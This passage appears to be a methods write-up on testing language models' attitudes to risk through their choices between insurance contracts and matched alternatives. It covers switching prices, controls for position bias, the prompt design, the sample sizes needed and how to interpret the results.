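A risk-neutral model is indifferent between matched contracts because both give it the same average payoff. It still has to choose one, and its choice may depend on something irrelevant. If the model is biased towards the first option and the insurance is always listed first, it will choose insurance in every run, just as a very risk-averse model would.

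Showing each pair in both orders brings this model's rate down to 50%. But a mildly risk-averse model with a strong position bias would also score 50%. Swapping the order doesn't help with a model that breaks ties in favour of certainty, because full insurance gives a certain outcome wherever it appears in the list. GPT-5.6 seemed to break ties this way when it took a sure 10 over a coin toss for 20.

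The tester can resolve these ties by raising the price of the insuring contract until the model switches to its match. Suppose full insurance and its match both cost 9, and the model takes the insurance. If it switches as soon as the insurance costs 9.01, it was only breaking a tie. If it keeps buying until the insurance costs 11.60, it is giving up 2.60 on average to avoid the risk. The model's switching price is the extra charge at which it is indifferent between the two contracts. If the model prefers the match at equal prices, the tester raises the price of the match instead, and the switching price is negative.

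Position bias moves the switching price in opposite directions in the two orders. Suppose being listed first is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral model. The model will pay up to 0.5 extra for insurance listed first, but will take insurance listed second only if it is at least 0.5 cheaper. The two switching prices average zero, which is the correct value for a risk-neutral model. If a model's switching price would be 2.6 without the bias, it would be 3.1 in one order and 2.1 in the other. As with the portfolios, the tester should correct each pair separately.

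Asking the model how much extra it would pay would be quicker, but its answer might contradict its choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had one gamble with a likely but modest prize and one with an unlikely but larger prize. The models chose between the gambles in some sessions and named a selling price for each in others. A randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% of the time at the highest.

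In most of the disagreements, the models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people did in psychologists' experiments in the 1970s. Random variation between answers can't explain all of this, because 27.1% would still disagree at the highest settings even if we paired the choices and prices as favourably as possible. A tester who relied on stated prices would therefore tend to find these models less cautious than their choices suggest. A shopping agent's job is to choose a policy, so its choices are the better guide.

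### What switching prices say about two models

Formally, the switching price ρ satisfies

w + g ∼ w + f − ρ

where w is the existing risk, f is the insurance after its premium, g is the matched contract after the same premium, and ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. For an agent that prefers more money, ρ is the most it would pay to exchange g for f. This is the extra payment that Maccheroni and colleagues use to compare Ann and Bob.

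By their Theorem 4, Bob is more risk averse than Ann in the weaker sense, which the economist Menahem Yaari proposed in 1969, if and only if

ρ(Bob) ≥ ρ(Ann)

for every existing risk, every full-insurance contract and every match to it.

The main example of full insurance shows why. Insurance leaves a sure 22, while the matched contract is a gamble that leaves 7, 16 or 43. If Ann's switching price is 2.6, she finds this gamble as good as a sure 19.4. If Bob's is 4, he finds it as good as a sure 18. Any sure amount that Ann would accept instead of the gamble is at least 19.4, so Bob would accept it too because it is more than 18. The same argument applies to every gamble because, as in the proof of Theorem 1, some matched contract leaves amounts with the same distribution.

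Theorem 5 links Ross's stricter 1981 comparison to switching prices for partial insurance in the same way, if both agents' preferences are also continuous. Under Ross's comparison, Bob would pay at least as much as Ann to replace any gamble with a less spread-out one that has the same average. The theorem holds for either proportional or deductible-limit contracts.

A risk-neutral Ann has a switching price of zero for every pair. Maccheroni and colleagues show that comparing Bob with her gives the ordinary definitions of risk aversion. Bob is weakly risk averse if his switching prices for full insurance are never negative, and strongly risk averse if the same is true for partial insurance. Zero is therefore the natural benchmark for a model tested alone.

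Both theorems require the inequality to hold for every risk. If one model pays more than another on each of thirty pairs, the tester can rank them on those pairs, but a thirty-first pair could still reverse the order.

### Why partial cover needs finer measurement

The square-root agent's switching price in the main full-insurance example is about 2.6. For one-third cover, which leaves 14, 24 or 28, and the match that leaves 14, 22 or 30, we have to solve

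√(14 − ρ) + √(24 − ρ) + √(28 − ρ) = √14 + √22 + √30

and the answer is about 0.07. She would give up 12% of her average wealth of 22 for full insurance, but only 0.3% for one-third cover.

Mikaelson and colleagues' measurements were too coarse to detect the switching price for one-third cover. For their gambles in dollars, they offered 41 sure amounts, spaced at 2.5% of the average payoff. With an average payoff of 22, the equivalent spacing is 0.55. That spacing is fine enough to detect a switching price of 2.6, but it is almost eight times the switching price for one-third cover.

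A harsher match raises the switching price, but the tester can then miss what they are looking for. The table compares the square-root agent with the rank-dependent agent from earlier sections. The rank-dependent agent puts weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30 on its worst, middle and best outcomes, and is weakly but not strongly risk averse.

| Insurance leaves | Match leaves | Switching price, square-root agent | Switching price, rank-dependent agent |
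|---|---|---|---|
| 22 for certain (full) | 16, 22, 28 | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| 22 for certain (full) | 7, 16, 43 | 2.63 | 3.75 |
| 22 for certain (full) | 1, 22, 43 | 5.33 | 7.35 |
| 14, 24, 28 (one third) | 7, 24, 35 | 1.40 | 2.45 |
| 14, 24, 28 (one third) | 14, 22, 30 | 0.07 | −0.50 |
| 13, 19, 25 (half) | 13, 13, 31 | 0.52 | −1.50 |

The last two pairs show that the rank-dependent agent likes some added spreads. A tester who used only the first four pairs would miss this and conclude that it is the more cautious of the two agents.

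The final pair is a better test than the one above it. The agent has 31 and is equally likely to lose 24, 12 or nothing. Half cover costs 6 and pays 12, 6 or 0 for those losses, while the match pays 12, 0 or 6. The match still leaves the worst outcome unchanged, but it moves each of the other two by 6 instead of 2, so both agents' switching prices are further from zero. The tester can choose any coverage share below 1.

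### What to show the model

A prompt for the main pair might read as follows.

> You have $31,000. Someone will draw one of three numbered balls at random. You lose $21,000 if it is ball 1, $6,000 if it is ball 2 and nothing if it is ball 3. Before the draw, you must take one of two agreements. Each costs $9,000, and any payment is certain and immediate. Agreement A pays $21,000 for ball 1, $6,000 for ball 2 and nothing for ball 3. Agreement B pays $6,000 for ball 1, nothing for ball 2 and $21,000 for ball 3. Which agreement do you take?

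The prompt avoids the words "insurance" and "premium" because a model may have learned that sensible people buy insurance. The amounts are in thousands because some models treat small sums as arithmetic exercises. The square-root agent's switching prices become about $2,600 for this pair and $70 for one-third cover.

Other prompts change the losses, and those about full insurance also change the price or the policyholder's wealth. Some pairs should involve much larger sums, because several leading models become more cautious as the stakes rise.

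Each question should go to the model in a new conversation, as in Buchanan and Foster, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. For each question, the insuring agreement should be option A half the time and option B the other half.

#### Checking that the model understands

The tester first asks the model how much money it would have left for each ball under each agreement. For example, it would have $16,000 left with ball 2 under agreement B. A model that answers incorrectly may have misunderstood the agreements it is choosing between.

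This has some precedent with AI agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), in which models played buyers and expert sellers, used its comprehension questions to write hints, which it added to every prompt to help the models understand the trade-offs. Hints are reasonable in a study of markets, but here they could hide the behaviour being tested. If the prompt includes a reminder to combine the loss with the payment, the tester can't learn whether the model would have done so without it. The tester should therefore ask the comprehension questions in separate conversations from the choices.

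The price can provide a further check. If agreement A costs over $15,000 more than B, it leaves a sure amount below $7,000, while B leaves at least $7,000 whichever ball is drawn. No attitude to risk justifies taking A at that price, so a model that takes it has probably either miscalculated or followed a rule such as "always cover the loss".

#### Controls

In the first control, the model has $31,000 and, like the farmer with no crop, no possible loss, so its switching price should be zero. If it pays extra for agreement A, it may favor ball 1 or getting the largest payment first.

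The second control keeps both agreements but reassigns the losses among the balls. If the model loses $6,000 for ball 1, nothing for ball 2 and $21,000 for ball 3, agreement B becomes full insurance. Agreement A now leaves the model with $37,000, $28,000 or $1,000, so a risk-averse model should switch to B.

The third control removes the agreements and lists only the final amounts. The model chooses between a sure $22,000 and an equal chance of $7,000, $16,000 or $43,000, and the tester lowers the sure amount until the model switches to the gamble. If the model pays nothing extra in the first version but gives up $2,600 for certainty in this one, it is probably ignoring correlation.

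The opposite could also happen, with a model paying extra only in the original version. It might choose agreement A there because the payments match the losses exactly, without working out what it would have left. The word "lose", which the list of final amounts doesn't contain, might also make it more likely to choose A. The theorems would not support calling such a model risk averse.

A model may neglect the existing loss only partly. *Too risky to hedge an experiment on narrow bracketing* gave each participant both investment and insurance decisions, and estimated how strongly each person tended to consider decisions in isolation. According to the paper, sorting people into those who do this completely and those who don't can exaggerate the problem, because people who do it partly are counted as doing it completely. A tester can likewise compare a model's two switching prices to estimate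 how much it neglects the loss. A model that would pay $1,300 with the agreements and $2,600 with the final amounts seems to take some account of the loss, so it doesn't belong in the same category as a model that ignores the loss entirely.

*PortBench* (2026), which examined 330 portfolios chosen by ten models, provides further evidence that this control matters. The portfolios held 73 assets on average, but much of the weight was in assets that tend to move together. When the researchers gave equal weights to a model's holdings within each asset class, estimated volatility fell in 271 of the portfolios, and by an average of 8.5% across all 330. Correlation within the asset classes accounted for about three quarters of the difference in variance. The models may have knowingly accepted this risk in pursuit of higher returns, an explanation that the test with fixed and equal averages would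 rule out.

#### Reasoning and refusals

The tester should repeat the test with reasoning on and off if the model has both settings. This shows the effect of reasoning more directly than a comparison of different models, such as the one by Ge and colleagues. The results with reasoning are the relevant ones for a shopping agent that reasons before it buys.

The tester should count refusals separately, because if they are silently dropped, the remaining answers might come disproportionately from one order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused up to 33% of questions about some gambles presented without a story, and neither the average payoff nor the spread explained the pattern.

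#### Contracts held back for prediction

Finally, the tester sets some contracts aside, estimates the model's risk attitude from the rest, and predicts its choices among the ones set aside. Suppose a model's switching prices are about 0.28 and 2.63 on the first two pairs in the table of switching prices. A square-root utility function fits both, and it predicts 5.33 on the third pair and 0.52 for half cover. If the model's switching price for half cover is −1.50, that utility function is wrong, and so is any other concave one.

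A more demanding test holds back a whole type of contract. The tester could estimate the model's risk attitude from its choices among proportional contracts, then predict its choices among deductible-limit contracts, which look different in a prompt but can leave identical final amounts. The predictions should beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the model always takes the insurance if its extra cost is below a fixed amount. When researchers used human participants' lottery choices to predict insurance purchases, the predictions failed a similar comparison.

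### How many answers the test needs

Suppose a model chooses the insuring contract 55% of the time, after the tester has balanced the order. To distinguish this from 50%, the number of independent answers has to be about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is 0.55. The figure of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 50%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the true rate is p. The answer is about 780. The number falls quickly as the preference becomes stronger.

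| True rate of choosing insurance | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

The choice of contracts therefore greatly affects how many answers the tester needs. Suppose a language model has square-root utility, its choices follow the logit model, and it takes full insurance over the main match 95% of the time at equal prices. With the same noise, it would take one-third cover over its mild match only 52% of the time, and the tester would need more than 5,000 answers to detect the preference. With the half-cover pair, the rate would be 65%, and about 80 answers would be enough.

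If the tester collects 780 answers and they split evenly, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 46.5% to 53.5%, so the model may have a very small preference for insurance. Reporting a range for the switching price is therefore better than declaring the model indifferent.

The figure of 780 also applies only to repeated answers to one question. To estimate the rate for contracts in general with the same precision, the tester needs about 160 pairs and must ask about each one 20 times, for a total of 3,200 answers. This assumes that the true rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example.

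For models that switch abruptly, the tester should try prices between those already tested instead of repeating the same ones. Halving the interval seven times narrows a range of $6,000 to less than $50, fine enough to find a switching price of $70. Even if the tester presents the options in both orders and repeats each question a few times, this takes far fewer answers than estimating a rate near 50%.

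A full test is still practical. With 40 pairs of contracts, two orders, seven prices, ten repeats and three versions (the contracts with a loss, the contracts without one, and the final amounts alone), it requires 16,800 answers for each reasoning setting. Buchanan and Foster collected a similar number, 16,000, to estimate the risk attitude of some closed models.

### From results to conclusions

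A model has a switching price only if it buys the insurance below some price and refuses it above that price. A model that buys at an extra $3,000 but refuses at an extra $1,000 doesn't have one. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded results that failed a similar check. In one of their tests, Qwen3 8B's certainty equivalent appeared to shift by 4.12 Tokens, the largest shift in that part of the benchmark, but its choices didn't change consistently as the sure amount rose. Without the check, they might have reported this as a strong reaction to the stakes.

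The tester should also decide before the test how much variation between wordings is acceptable. A model whose switching price ranges from $2,300 to $2,900 across equivalent prompts is clearly risk averse on that pair. If the range is −$1,000 to $4,000, the average of $1,500 depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the model.

The conclusions below apply to the contracts and amounts the tester tried. "Positive" means reliably above zero after averaging the two orders, and "negative" means reliably below zero.

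| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Switching prices are close to zero for all contracts, and the tester has not tried the final amounts alone | Risk neutral or ignoring correlation |
| Close to zero for all contracts and for the final amounts alone | Risk neutral |
| Close to zero for contracts, but positive for the final amounts alone | Risk averse, but ignoring correlation when choosing contracts |
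| Positive for contracts, but close to zero for the final amounts alone | Drawn to payments that match the loss, or put off by the word "lose" |
| Positive for full and partial insurance, with similar figures for the final amounts alone | Consistent with strong risk aversion |
| Positive for full insurance, but negative for some partial insurance | Consistent with weak risk aversion, but not strongly risk averse |
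| Positive for full insurance, and too close to zero to classify for partial insurance | Consistent with weak risk aversion; the partial test needs wider spreads or more answers |
| Negative for full and partial insurance, with similar figures for the final amounts alone | Consistent with risk seeking |
| Positive or negative when there is no existing loss | Prefers a particular event or payment pattern, so the other results are unreliable |
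| Takes full insurance even when the alternative is better in every case | Miscalculating, or following a rule to insure at any price |
| Changes sign between equivalent wordings, or choices do not follow the price | No stable attitude |
| Stable on the original contracts, but no better than a simple rule at predicting those held back | A reproducible pattern of answers, but no evidence of a general risk attitude |
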